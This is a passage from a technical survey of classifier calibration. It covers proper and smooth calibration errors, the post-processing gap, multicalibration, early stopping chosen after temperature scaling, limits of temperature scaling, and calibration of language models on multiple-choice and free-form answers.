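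Weaker definitions avoid this. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) considers yes-or-no questions about groups of classes, such as whether an image shows any kind of animal. The model's answer is the sum of its probabilities for the classes in the group, and this sum must have a low smooth calibration error for every possible group. The paper's methods achieve this with time and data that grow polynomially with the number of classes, even though the number of groups grows exponentially.

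### Proper calibration errors

Gruber and Buettner kept the full definition and looked for a quantity that one can still estimate. They first ranked the existing measures from largest to smallest: the error for the full list, the class-by-class error, the top-answer error and ECE. Each is at least as large as the next. For ten classes, they proved that the other three can all be zero while the full error is at least 0.94, out of a maximum of about 1.41.

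A proper loss splits into calibration error and refinement error, for whole lists of class probabilities as well as for single probabilities. The proper calibration error is the calibration part. For squared loss, it is the average squared distance between the predicted list and the actual class frequencies among inputs that receive that list. One cannot observe these frequencies, so the error generally has no unbiased estimator. But a reversible recalibration method, such as temperature scaling, changes only the calibration error, so the fall in loss exactly equals the fall in calibration error. The average loss on a test set, before and after recalibration, gives an easy and unbiased estimate of this fall.

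Gruber and Buettner tested several recalibration methods on image classifiers with test sets of different sizes. The improvement measured by the usual estimators varied with the size of the test set, and on small test sets some estimators suggested that calibration had become worse. The square root of the Brier score gave stable results at every size.

The Brier score is also an upper bound on the corresponding calibration error, but the bound is often very loose because the score includes the refinement error. The bound becomes tight only as accuracy approaches 100%, so it is of little use for comparing the calibration of networks with different accuracies.

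*V-ECE* (2026) estimates such errors more directly by fitting a recalibration function and using it to judge where the predictions are wrong. For a proper calibration error based on a strictly proper loss, the estimate is exact only if the fitted function gives the true frequencies. For ECE-like errors, which average absolute gaps, the function only has to show whether each true frequency lies above or below the prediction.

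Neither approach removes the jump. When the predictions in the two-input example change from 0.5 to 0.49 and 0.51, the proper calibration error for squared loss rises from 0 to 0.2401, because it allows any correction, however abrupt. The smooth calibration error stays small because it is tied to how much a gradual correction could lower the loss.

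## Local optimality as an explanation of calibration (2023 to 2026)

Networks can be calibrated without finding the true probabilities that minimise a proper loss. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) proved that a model is close to calibrated exactly when no gentle change to its outputs would lower its loss by much, which is a weaker condition than minimising the loss.

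### A miscalibrated logistic regression

Minimising a proper loss does not guarantee calibrated predictions when the choice of models is limited, although many people believe it does. According to the user guide of scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library, logistic regression is well calibrated by default because it minimises cross-entropy directly. Błasiok and colleagues gave a counterexample with a single input x. Half of the cases have label 0, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and the other half have label 1, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The label is therefore always 0 when x is below −1 and always 1 when x is above 1, and the two labels are equally common in between.

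Logistic regression can only output a sigmoid of a straight line. With unlimited data, the line with the lowest cross-entropy is about 1.45x. The model then predicts 0.79 at x = 0.9, where the event happens half the time, and 0.83 at x = 1.1, where the event is certain. Its ECE is about 12%.

One of the available models, a flat line that predicts 0.5 for every input, is perfectly calibrated. But its cross-entropy is 0.69 and the miscalibrated model's is 0.42, so minimising the loss leads to the miscalibrated model. The true probabilities have a cross-entropy of 0.35, but they do not follow a sigmoid, so more data would not help.

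The smooth calibration error (smCE) is much smaller, at about 0.01. Predictions that are too high lie next to predictions that are too low, and smCE lets such errors partly cancel.

### Perfect calibration and post-processing

Someone who knew the true frequencies could repair any miscalibrated model without retraining it, by replacing each prediction with the frequency of the outcome among cases that receive that prediction. For any strictly proper loss, a predictor f is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function κ applied to its outputs lowers the expected loss.

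The proof groups cases by their prediction v. If f is calibrated, the event happens with frequency v in each group. Because the loss is proper, replacing v with κ(v) cannot lower the expected loss in that group. Averaging over all values of v proves one direction. For the other, suppose that f is not calibrated, and let κ(v) be the true frequency in the group with prediction v. Because the loss is strictly proper, replacing v with κ(v) lowers the expected loss wherever the two differ.

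A model can satisfy the condition even if its loss is high. For example, a forecaster who always gives the long-term frequency of rain satisfies it. The condition also suggests which kinds of model should end up calibrated. A decision tree sorts inputs into leaves and gives each leaf a probability, so it can carry out any post-processing of its predictions by changing those probabilities. If training minimises the loss over the leaf probabilities, it also removes the calibration error, at least on the training data.

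Neural networks cannot be expected to compute every κ, since some functions jump at countless points. Allowing arbitrary functions also brings back the jump in ECE. In the earlier example with predictions of 0.49 and 0.51, one such function would lower the squared loss from 0.2401 to 0.

### The post-processing gap

Błasiok and colleagues therefore allowed only gentle corrections, which replace a prediction v with v + η(v), where η is 1-Lipschitz and the result stays between 0 and 1. Such a correction never reverses the order of two predictions, and it can at most double the distance between them. The post-processing gap (pGap) is the largest reduction in expected squared loss that a gentle correction can achieve:

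pGap = E[(y − f)²] − min over η of E[(y − f − η(f))²].

They proved that

smCE² ≤ pGap ≤ 2 · smCE.

Both halves follow from multiplying out the square. A correction η reduces the loss by

2 · E[η(f)(y − f)] − E[η(f)²].

For the upper bound, η is one of the weight functions over which smCE takes its maximum, so the first term is at most 2 · smCE. The second term can only make the reduction smaller.

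For the lower bound, let w be the weight function that attains the maximum, so that E[w(f)(y − f)] = smCE. The correction η = smCE · w is still 1-Lipschitz because smCE is at most 1. It reduces the loss by 2 · smCE² − smCE² · E[w(f)²], which is at least smCE² because w lies between −1 and 1. If a corrected prediction falls outside [0, 1], moving it to the nearest endpoint brings it closer to both possible outcomes, which lowers the loss further.

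For the predictions 0.49 and 0.51, smCE is 0.0049, so the upper bound is 0.0098. The best gentle correction doubles the distance between the predictions, moving them to 0.48 and 0.52. This lowers the squared loss from 0.2401 to 0.2304, so pGap is 0.0097, close to the upper bound. A model that always predicts 0.7 for an event that happens 60% of the time attains the lower bound. Its smCE is 0.1, and correcting the prediction to 0.6 lowers the loss from 0.25 to 0.24, so pGap is 0.01, exactly smCE². The constants in the theorem therefore cannot be improved.

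Local optimality in this sense is different from convergence of gradient descent. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) shows that, for squared loss and a linear last layer, the residuals y − f at convergence are uncorrelated with each feature that feeds into that layer. This follows because the derivative of the loss with respect to each last-layer weight is zero. The residuals are then also uncorrelated with f, which is a weighted sum of the features. Calibration also requires them to be uncorrelated with every other function of f, including nonlinear ones. In the example with overlapping classes, logistic regression satisfies the corresponding condition for cross-entropy, since its residuals average zero and are uncorrelated with x, but it is still miscalibrated.

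### Cross-entropy and logits

For cross-entropy, the same definition on probabilities does not work. Suppose the event has a 10% chance in half of the cases and a 90% chance in the other half, and a model predicts ε and 1 − ε respectively. As ε shrinks to zero, smCE tends to only 0.05, but the cross-entropy grows without limit, and so does the reduction from correcting the predictions to 0.1 and 0.9.

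Błasiok and colleagues solved this by correcting the logit t instead, replacing it with t + η(t), where η is 1-Lipschitz and lies between −4 and 4. They paired this with a version of smCE whose weights depend on the logit and may change by at most a quarter as much as the logit does. The quarter is the steepest slope of the sigmoid, so every weight function that the ordinary smCE allows is also allowed here. The logit version is therefore never smaller than the ordinary one. It satisfies

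2 · smCE² ≤ pGap ≤ 4 · smCE,

with both quantities measured on logits.

In the logistic regression example, one gentle correction sets logits between −0.9 and 0.9 to zero, moves the others 0.9 closer to zero and then doubles them. This lowers the cross-entropy from 0.42 to 0.38. Logistic regression cannot produce the corrected logits because they are no longer linear in x.

These theorems cover two classes. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, proved a version for the confidence in the top answer among any number of classes. They wrote it for language models, but the argument applies to any classifier. A correction multiplies the probability of the top answer by e^τ, where τ may depend on the confidence, and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. Among predictions with confidence c and accuracy a, it changes the average cross-entropy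 by

log(1 − c + c·e^τ) − a·τ.

This function is convex in τ, and its slope at τ = 0 is c − a. Leaving the predictions unchanged is therefore optimal exactly when confidence equals accuracy.

### Structural risk minimisation

The theorems turn the question of why networks are calibrated into the question of why training should leave no gentle correction unused. Błasiok and colleagues could answer this for structural risk minimisation, a method that penalises complex models. From a family of models, it picks the one that minimises

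E[(y − f)²] + λ · μ(f),

where μ(f) measures the model's complexity, for instance by its number of layers, and λ is the price of one unit of complexity. The result needs two assumptions. Applying a gentle correction to a model in the family must give another model in the family, and this must raise the complexity by at most 1. Then pGap is at most λ, and smCE is at most √λ.

To prove this, let f be the chosen model and κ(f) the same model after any gentle correction. Since f minimises the penalised loss,

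loss(f) + λμ(f) ≤ loss(κ(f)) + λμ(κ(f)) ≤ loss(κ(f)) + λμ(f) + λ.

Subtracting λμ(f) shows that the correction lowers the loss by at most λ.

With λ = 0.0001, smCE is at most 0.01, however far the model is from the true probabilities. The result does not cover logistic regression, because gently correcting a logistic regression model's output can produce a model outside the family. Deep networks come much closer to being closed under such corrections, since a few extra layers can compute a smooth function of the output. But the proof assumes unlimited data and an exact minimum over the whole family, and neither holds when networks are trained in practice.

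### From the theorem to real networks

Błasiok and colleagues suggested three informal reasons why ordinary training might still end near local optimality. One is that if a network were badly calibrated, a slightly deeper one could have a noticeably lower test loss, and the builders of a state-of-the-art network would probably have tried adding layers. This assumes that they can train the added layers well.

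Another reason relies on implicit regularisation, the hypothesis that gradient descent on a neural network behaves as if it minimised the loss plus some unknown penalty on complexity. If this is true, and the penalty grows only mildly when a gentle correction is added, the result on structural risk minimisation applies. The last reason is that changing a deep network's parameters so that it computes κ(f) instead of f may be an easy update, which gradient descent would have made by the end of training if it lowered the loss.

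| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no post-processing lowers a strictly proper loss | Proved |
| A small pGap implies a small smCE, and the reverse | Proved for two classes |
| Structural risk minimisation gives a small pGap | Proved for unlimited data, an exact minimum and a family closed under gentle corrections |
| Gradient descent on a deep network leaves no easy correction unused | Conjectured |
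| With enough data, a network that is locally optimal on training loss is also locally optimal on test loss | Argued informally |

Błasiok and colleagues acknowledged that they had no proof for deep networks trained with gradient descent on natural data. A proof is difficult partly because nobody has formally defined natural data, or the architectures and training settings that people use. Nakkiran and colleagues consider the conjecture plausible because it requires only that training make the improvements that are easy to learn, not that it find the best network.

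Of the three reasons, the one about added layers seems the weakest. Miscalibration adds very little to the loss. Correcting a model that is overconfident by five percentage points everywhere could lower its squared loss by only 0.0025, and for a model overconfident by one point, by only 0.0001. Gentle corrections also preserve the order of the predictions, so they usually change few answers, and builders who compare networks by accuracy would hardly notice them. Gradient descent, by contrast, minimizes the loss directly and can accumulate gains of this size over many steps.

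### Training loss and test loss

Calibration on new data requires local optimality on the test loss, but training lowers the training loss. Błasiok and colleagues use this difference to explain both the overconfident networks of 2017 and the calibrated ones that came later.

The earlier two-class network, which gets every training example right and has logits of 4 or −4, is close to locally optimal on the data it has memorised but far from it on new data. Dividing the logits by 1.82 would minimise its test loss but raise its training loss from 0.018 to 0.105, so gradient descent would not make this change and would undo it if it were made.

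When a network passes only once or a few times over an enormous dataset, most examples are new to it, so an update that lowers the training loss tends to lower the test loss as well. If gradient descent has already made the easy corrections that lower the training loss, such corrections can do little more to lower the test loss. The same is true of small networks that cannot memorise their data, such as LeNet. Local optimality also offers a reason for Carrell and colleagues' finding that training ECE is usually near zero.

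Temperature scaling is a rough check of local optimality, because dividing moderate-sized logits by a temperature above ½ is a gentle correction. On CIFAR-100, it lowered the test cross-entropy of Guo and colleagues' 110-layer ResNet by about 30% but hardly changed LeNet's. The two-class theorems do not strictly apply to 100 classes, but the ResNet was clearly far from locally optimal on test data, and LeNet may have been close to locally optimal.

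Local optimality could also explain why some networks are underconfident. Label smoothing minimises a proper loss on softened labels, so a locally optimal network would be calibrated for those labels and underconfident about the real ones. It is still unclear whether this is why ConvNeXt and EVA-02 are underconfident.

### Multicalibration

A model can be calibrated overall and still be wrong about particular groups. If it predicts a 20% risk for everyone, and the true risk is 10% for one half of the patients and 30% for the other, its predictions are perfectly calibrated but misleading for every patient. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration to rule this out, with fairness in mind. In the general form now in use, a predictor is multicalibrated up to γ if

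|E[c(x, f(x)) · (y − f(x))]| ≤ γ

for every function c in some class, called the auditors. An auditor takes the input and the prediction and outputs a number between −1 and 1. If it outputs 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, the condition limits the group's average error multiplied by its share of the population. With γ = 0.01, the average prediction for a group that makes up 10% of cases can be off by at most 10 percentage points. For a group of 1% the condition guarantees nothing.

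The 2017 paper also showed how to multicalibrate a model by repeatedly correcting it. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) examines whether minimising the loss can multicalibrate a model without these corrections. The auditors are all the ReLU networks with k units, and the predictor is the ReLU network with n units that has the lowest expected squared loss.

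1. Suppose an auditor c finds a violation, so that β = E[c · (y − f)] is larger than γ in absolute value. The algebra behind the bound on pGap shows that f + βc, cut off at 0 and 1, has a loss at least β² lower than f.
2. A network can compute this corrected predictor with n units for f, k units for c and two more to cut off the values. The best network with n + k + 2 units must therefore have a loss more than γ² lower than the best one with n units.
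3. The lowest achievable loss never rises with size, and it always lies between 0 and 1. It cannot keep falling by more than γ² every k + 2 units, so this can happen for at most (k + 2)/γ² different values of n.

The best network of a given size is multicalibrated up to γ against all auditors with k units, except at a limited number of sizes. With k = 1,000 and γ = 0.05, at most about 401,000 sizes are exceptions, or 0.4% of all sizes up to 100 million. Adding a small penalty on the number of units removes the exceptions. Unlike earlier results of this kind, the proof does not assume that the network's predictions are close to the true probabilities.

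Błasiok and colleagues also showed that the bound on the number of unlucky sizes cannot be improved by more than a constant factor for functions that depend on only a few of their inputs. A better bound for networks would have to use some property that these functions lack. The theorem concerns the best network of each size, which gradient descent may not find, and they warned against concluding that fairness requires no further effort. The guarantee covers only groups that can be identified from the input, and it gives small groups little protection.

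*When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) compares ordinary training with algorithms that explicitly enforce multicalibration. The experiments included more than 45,000 runs of these algorithms and covered five tabular, two image and two language datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as seniors or Black women. The algorithms did not improve the calibration error of the worst-off group for simple neural networks on tabular data, but they could help large image and language models.

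The tabular results support the theory, although the groups were much simpler than the auditors it allows. The results for large models are less encouraging, because larger networks should be better able to correct themselves. The discrepancy may arise because the theorem assumes unlimited data, whereas these models learned each task from a finite dataset.

### Guarantees for finite data

Later work has tried to replace the assumption of unlimited data. Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, proved that smCE on new data is at most the training smCE plus a term that grows with the complexity of the model family and shrinks with the number of examples. They then bounded the training smCE for particular algorithms. With cross-entropy, the slope of the loss in an example's logit is the prediction minus the label. smCE uses the same residual with the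 opposite sign. If the training smCE is large, some smooth change to the logits would therefore lower the training loss, and an algorithm that follows these slopes can find it.

Gradient boosting is such an algorithm. It adds decision trees one at a time, fitting each tree to the current slopes. Futami and Nitanda proved that after T trees, the lowest training smCE reached so far is at most a constant divided by T + 2. Their proof requires trees at least as deep as the number of input variables. With 20 variables, a tree that deep can have about a million leaves, and the complexity term is small only if there are many more examples than leaves. Futami and Nitanda point out that shallow trees are often well calibrated in practice, and the theorem does not explain those cases.

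For networks with one hidden layer, they assumed that the network has a very large number of hidden units and that a certain approximation of it can separate the training data with a margin m. Under these assumptions, gradient descent can bring both smCE and the error rate down to any ε. One version of the theorem needs on the order of 1/(m²ε⁴) examples. For m = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, this is 16 million, before constants and logarithmic factors.

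The separation assumption makes this a weak explanation of calibration. The proof bounds the training smCE by the average distance between predictions and labels, so the smCE is small because the network fits every label. A network that is almost always right and almost always certain is calibrated, but the puzzle is why networks that are often wrong are still calibrated. Futami and Nitanda call the assumption strong and name weaker conditions as future work.

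*L₂-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (Fujisawa and Futami, 2025) gives a finite-data version of the result on structural risk minimisation. Fujisawa and Futami criticised the original result for assuming unlimited data and an abstract measure of complexity, and replaced that measure with the ordinary squared-length penalty. If the model family is closed under gentle corrections, the training smCE is at most √(λ + δ), where λ is the strength of the penalty and δ is how far training stopped short of the minimum. A weaker penalty lowers the bound for training data but permits more complex models, which raises the bound for new data.

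They then checked closure for kernel methods, whose predictions are weighted sums of similarities to the training examples. It holds for the Laplace kernel, a common measure of similarity, when there is one input variable, but fails when there are more. It also fails for the Gaussian kernel. They still bounded smCE in those cases, but the bound tightens more slowly as the data grow. The one-variable case covers recalibration, where the only input is another model's logit. For most other uses, closure cannot be assumed, even in flexible families.

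### Does local optimality explain calibration?

One can object that if pGap is small exactly when smCE is small, then explaining a network's calibration by its local optimality seems only to restate that the network is calibrated.

This criticism is correct about the theorem alone, because an equivalence cannot explain either of its sides. The explanation has to come from the claim that training produces local optimality, which is unproven. But the theorem makes that claim easier to examine, because it replaces a question about frequencies with one about optimisation. The answer depends on three conditions that one can check without measuring calibration on test data: whether the loss is proper, whether the model can represent gentle corrections, and whether training loss tracks test loss. Logistic regression on overlapping classes fails the second condition, and the ResNets of 2017 failed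 the third.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the conjecture by extending it to the meaning of language models' answers. They predicted that a model would be calibrated if it could easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers before writing them. They trained small add-ons to predict this distribution for models of five sizes, each answering in three styles, without using any correct answers. The models whose add-ons did well were also better calibrated. In a separate comparison of three related models, the two trained only with cross-entropy were better calibrated than the one also trained on preferences, with a loss that is not proper.

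A restatement of calibration could not have predicted this, but the tests cover a limited set of models, and the link between the add-ons and calibration is a correlation. The larger weakness is that, unless someone specifies in advance which corrections a given network can learn easily, any miscalibrated network can be explained afterwards by saying that its correction was too hard. The theory also does not predict how large the calibration error will be. Because smCE can be as large as the square root of pGap, even a network within 0.001 of local optimality in squared loss could be overconfident by about three percentage points.

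## Calibration and discrimination peak at different points of training (2025)

A network that trains on the same examples many times can move far from local optimality on new ones, so its calibration depends on when training stops. Developers who use early stopping usually keep the version with the lowest loss on validation data. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues argued that this is often the wrong version, because calibration error and refinement error tend to reach their minima at different times and only calibration error can be repaired after training.

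### Measuring both errors during training

The argument rests on a theorem about the split of a proper loss into these two errors. Let g be any function that turns one list of class probabilities into another. Then

refinement error of f = min over g of loss(g(f)),

calibration error of f = loss(f) − min over g of loss(g(f)),

where the loss is the expected loss on new data. The best g replaces each prediction with the class frequencies among the cases that receive it. The theorem holds for any proper loss and any number of classes. If g may only make gentle changes, the reduction in squared loss is the post-processing gap (pGap).

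Recalibration can therefore measure both errors during training. After each epoch, one fits a correction on the validation data. The loss after the correction estimates the refinement error, and the reduction in loss estimates the calibration error. Allowing every possible g would overfit a finite validation set, so Berta and colleagues use temperature scaling, which fits only one number. They wrote a faster routine for finding the temperature so that one can run it after every epoch.

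If the correction is not the best possible, the calibration error left in the loss is counted as refinement error. *V-ECE* reduces this bias by adding boosted decision trees to temperature scaling. On average, its estimate never exceeds the true calibration error. In tests built from *CalArena* (2026), a large benchmark of recalibration methods, *V-ECE* was among the most accurate of 17 estimators with two classes and the most accurate of five with more than two.

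In the two-class example above, further training raised the network's test accuracy from 90% to 92% but also raised its test loss from 0.327 to 0.338, so ordinary early stopping would keep the earlier version. Temperature scaling lowers the loss to 0.325 for the earlier version and 0.279 for the later one, making the later version clearly better. Berta and colleagues recommend choosing the epoch with the lowest validation loss after temperature scaling and using the scaled network.

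Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Hoc Reversal*, had already found in experiments that corrections after training can reverse the ranking of epochs. The effect was strongest when many labels were wrong. On a version of CIFAR-10 in which human annotators had mislabelled about 40% of the images, the best temperature rose during training. The researchers suggest that a network keeps learning useful patterns from the correct labels while it memorises the wrong ones. Many of their largest gains came from combining temperature scaling with averaging over several networks or epochs, so these gains do not measure the effect of calibration alone.

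### Confidence level and expertise level

Berta and colleagues then studied a model in which both errors can be calculated. It has two equally common classes, whose inputs follow normal distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance. To keep the formulas simple, suppose the features are independent within each class and have variance 1. The true probability of the first class is then σ(w\*·x), where σ is the sigmoid and w\* = 2μ. A linear classifier predicts σ(w·x), where w is a weight vector at an angle θ to w\*.

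The classifier's logit z = w·x is normally distributed within each class. Its mean is m = w·μ in the first class and −m in the second, and its variance is |w|² in both. By Bayes' rule, the true logit of the first class among inputs with logit z is the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities:

((z + m)² − (z − m)²) / (2|w|²) = 2mz/|w|² = (a/|w|) · z, where a = |w\*| cos θ.

Berta and colleagues call |w| the confidence level and a the expertise level, which measures how well the classifier is aligned with the best one. The error rate is Φ(−a/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the refinement error also depends only on a. The classifier is calibrated exactly when |w| = a. Otherwise, temperature scaling with T = |w|/a removes all the calibration error, whereas in the model of Bai and colleagues a single temperature is only approximately right.

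Suppose w\* has length 2.5, so even the best classifier is wrong 10.6% of the time. The table compares two possible stages of training.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between w and w\* | 37° | 28° |
| Confidence level | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Expertise level | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Error rate | 15.9% | 13.6% |
| Cross-entropy | 0.356 | 0.365 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.052 |
| Refinement error | 0.356 | 0.312 |

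The earlier classifier is perfectly calibrated and has the lower cross-entropy. When the later classifier predicts 0.9, the event happens only 77% of the time. But scaling its outputs with a temperature of 1.82 lowers its cross-entropy to 0.312, which no correction of the earlier classifier can match.

Training adjusts the length of w to how well the classifier separates the training examples, which does not make the two levels equal on new data. After many passes, the classifier usually separates the training examples better than new ones, so the confidence level ends up too high.

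### Regularised logistic regression

The table's two stages are invented, so Berta and colleagues also studied logistic regression with weights learned from data. They let the numbers of examples and features grow in a fixed ratio. They varied the strength λ of a weight decay penalty instead of the training time. Lowering λ allows the weights to grow, much as longer training does.

Calibration error and refinement error were generally lowest at different values of λ, and the λ with the lowest cross-entropy was a compromise between them. In one setting, with two training examples per feature and a best possible error rate of 10%, minimising refinement error and then rescaling the weights lowered the final cross-entropy by 2%. Simulations with 2,000 examples closely matched the calculated curves. In other settings the reduction was as large as 25%.

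As λ falls, whether calibration error or refinement error reaches its minimum first depends on the features. If most features are about equally informative, calibration error almost always does, as Berta and colleagues also observed with image classifiers. If a few informative features are mixed with many poor ones, refinement error does, which they suggest may happen in genomics or in the analysis of tissue images. With a more even mix of good and bad features, either order is possible.

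When refinement error reaches its minimum before calibration error, the classifier that best separates the classes has a confidence level below its expertise level. It is therefore underconfident, and calibrating it requires a temperature below 1.

### Experiments

To test the method on images, Berta and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet and a WideResNet ten times each on three image datasets. Each run lasted 300 epochs, with 10% of the training images held out for validation. The table shows average test results when they chose the epoch by validation loss (left of the arrow) and by validation loss after temperature scaling (right). In both cases, they then applied temperature scaling to the chosen network.

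| Network | Data | Cross-entropy | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 0.161 → 0.154 | 94.6 → 95.1 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 1.015 → 0.983 | 73.2 → 73.0 |
| ResNet-18 | SVHN | 0.120 → 0.119 | 96.9 → 97.0 |
| WideResNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.123 → 0.120 | 95.9 → 96.3 |
| WideResNet | CIFAR-100 | 0.798 → 0.771 | 78.4 → 78.5 |
| WideResNet | SVHN | 0.109 → 0.109 | 97.3 → 97.3 |

Cross-entropy improved by about 3% on CIFAR-100, well outside the statistical uncertainty, but barely improved on SVHN. Choosing the epoch by accuracy or by squared loss worked about as well on CIFAR-10, but gave a cross-entropy 0.02 to 0.03 higher on CIFAR-100. The size of the effect also depends on the training recipe. Berta and colleagues switched off weight decay to make the effect larger in the graph that introduces the two separate minima.

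They also trained boosted decision trees and two kinds of multilayer perceptron on 196 tabular datasets with 1,000 to 100,000 examples each. They chose the stopping point and the other training settings by the loss after temperature scaling. On the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 examples, this lowered the test loss in most cases. Results on smaller datasets were noisy, and the advantage only became clear with about 1,600 validation examples. With fewer, fitting even a single temperature can lead to a poor choice of epoch.

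Ordinary early stopping can also leave little calibration error. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) based early stopping on the loss of a whole ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are averaged. Temperature scaling then brought no significant or consistent improvement. This does not show whether a later epoch would have been better after scaling.

*Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) applies the same division to training. Its method first trains the hidden layers to separate the classes, then freezes them and trains the last layer, using losses that include a penalty for miscalibration.

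### Repeated passes and fine-tuning

The separate minima help explain why calibration can get worse while a network is still improving. For example, fine-tuning a pretrained network for a particular task usually involves repeated passes over a small dataset, so the network can lose its calibration.

In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied a ResNet and a ViT on images and Llama3-8B, a language model that they fine-tuned on multiple-choice science questions. In all three, ECE fell to a minimum early in training and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. For example, the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-10 was lower at epoch 60 than at epoch 40 or epoch 200.

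Xie and colleagues kept a copy of the early network and penalised later versions for departing from its predictions. Berta and colleagues would instead keep a later version and recalibrate it with temperature scaling. The better choice depends on how much the refinement error still falls after the early epoch, which neither ECE nor accuracy measures.

Similar results exist outside classification. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) studied networks that predict properties of groups of atoms and estimate their own errors. During training on high-accuracy data, the networks got better at ranking predictions by reliability while their error estimates became less calibrated. Calibration worsened faster when the networks had been pretrained on less accurate data. In one test on unfamiliar systems, a calibration error for the estimated noise reached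 about 80 after 100 epochs of fine-tuning, compared with 14 after 300 epochs without pretraining.

But further training does not always improve discrimination. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested twelve confidence scores for language models on six models and three datasets. It measured how well each score ranked outputs by quality, not whether probabilities matched frequencies. Fine-tuning improved the ranking in only 104 of the 216 combinations of score, model and dataset, and the results could change considerably from one epoch to the next. Training for longer and then fitting a temperature is therefore not a safe rule.

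### Where one temperature is not enough

Temperature scaling works less well in general than it does in the Gaussian model. In *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, Chidambaram and Ge (2023) studied networks that confidently fit all of their training labels and whose logits change little close to the training examples. They proved that if many classes overlap, even a temperature chosen with knowledge of the true probabilities leaves a large error. With k classes, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities grows like log k, as it does for a model that gives all classes the same probability.

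Suppose there are 100 classes, and a certain kind of image is equally likely to belong to class A or class B. The network has memorised the label A for a similar training image, so it gives A a high logit and all other classes the same low one. A suitable temperature lowers the probability of A to 50%, but it spreads the remaining 50% evenly over the other 99 classes, so B gets about 0.5% instead of 50%. ECE would not reveal the problem, because the top answer has 50% confidence and is right half the time.

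Chidambaram and Ge also proved that, under further assumptions, a form of mixup that can blend more than two examples keeps the error bounded however much the classes overlap. Their experiments are less convincing than their proofs. For two normal distributions that overlap almost completely, they report a cross-entropy of 4.30 after temperature scaling and 0.82 with mixup. But a very high temperature turns every prediction into 50%, for a cross-entropy of only 0.69, so their fitted temperatures must have been far from the best ones, possibly because they followed Guo and colleagues' implementation. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, later reported that this code had a convergence problem, which its authors have since fixed.

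*Structured Matrix Scaling* also shows that temperature scaling can fail even with two classes. If the two normal distributions have different covariances, the squared terms in the ratio of densities no longer cancel, and the true logit generally contains a z² term, which neither temperature scaling nor Platt scaling can produce.

With many classes, matrix scaling is more flexible. If classes A and B regularly overlap, it can add part of A's logit to B's and so give both about 50%. But it overfitted badly in the 2017 experiments, so Berta and colleagues apply temperature scaling first and then add the other parameters, with penalties that increase with the number of classes and decrease with the number of held-out examples.

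Across 65 tabular datasets and seven kinds of model, the new method lowered the test cross-entropy by 0.021 on average. A good implementation of temperature scaling lowered it by 0.015, and matrix scaling without penalties raised it by 0.064. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling lowered the cross-entropy of a 110-layer ResNet by 0.602, almost as much as the new method's 0.608. For a LeNet, temperature scaling lowered it by 0.134 and the new method by 0.273. Judging that LeNet by its loss after temperature scaling would therefore have counted at least 0.139 of calibration error as refinement error.

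## Language models that are calibrated about meaning (2022 to 2026)

Local optimality is most plausible for networks that see nearly all of their training data only once or a few times, and base language models are the clearest case. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. A base model is trained only to predict the next token of existing text, with cross-entropy as its loss. One can therefore treat it as a classifier whose classes are the tokens and measure its calibration in the usual way.

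### Next tokens and multiple-choice answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. The prompt labeled the options with letters, so each answer was a single token. In this format the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tasks, including TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt contained five solved examples. Across the tasks in BIG Bench, a large collection of tests, there was no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration.

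OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the base version of GPT-4 as highly calibrated on multiple-choice exam questions. Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, made its calibration much worse. Even so, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found GPT-4 far better calibrated than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on questions from the US medical licensing exam. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 answers with a similar probability.

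These results depend on the question format. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. A model can choose among concrete options by comparing them, but to use "none of the above" correctly it has to judge each option on its own. In preliminary tests for *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), base models often had none of the letters A to D among their 20 most likely first tokens, so the researchers had to look for a better prompt.

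Free-form answers raise a further problem, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might write "Canberra" or "It's Canberra", and the probability of starting with "It's" reflects only a choice of wording. For this reason, Kadavath and colleagues did not expect calibrated answers from a model that could not see the answer options.

Calibration on single tokens does not carry over to whole answers either. Suppose all answers are five tokens long and a model gives its top token a probability of 80% at every position. For half of the questions this token is always right, and for the other half it is right 60% of the time, whatever the earlier tokens were. Overall the top token is right 80% of the time, so the model is calibrated on tokens. It gives the answer made up of its top tokens a probability of 0.8⁵, or 33%. But that answer is right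 54% of the time, because it is always right for the first half of the questions and right 8% of the time for the second half.

### Grouping answers by meaning

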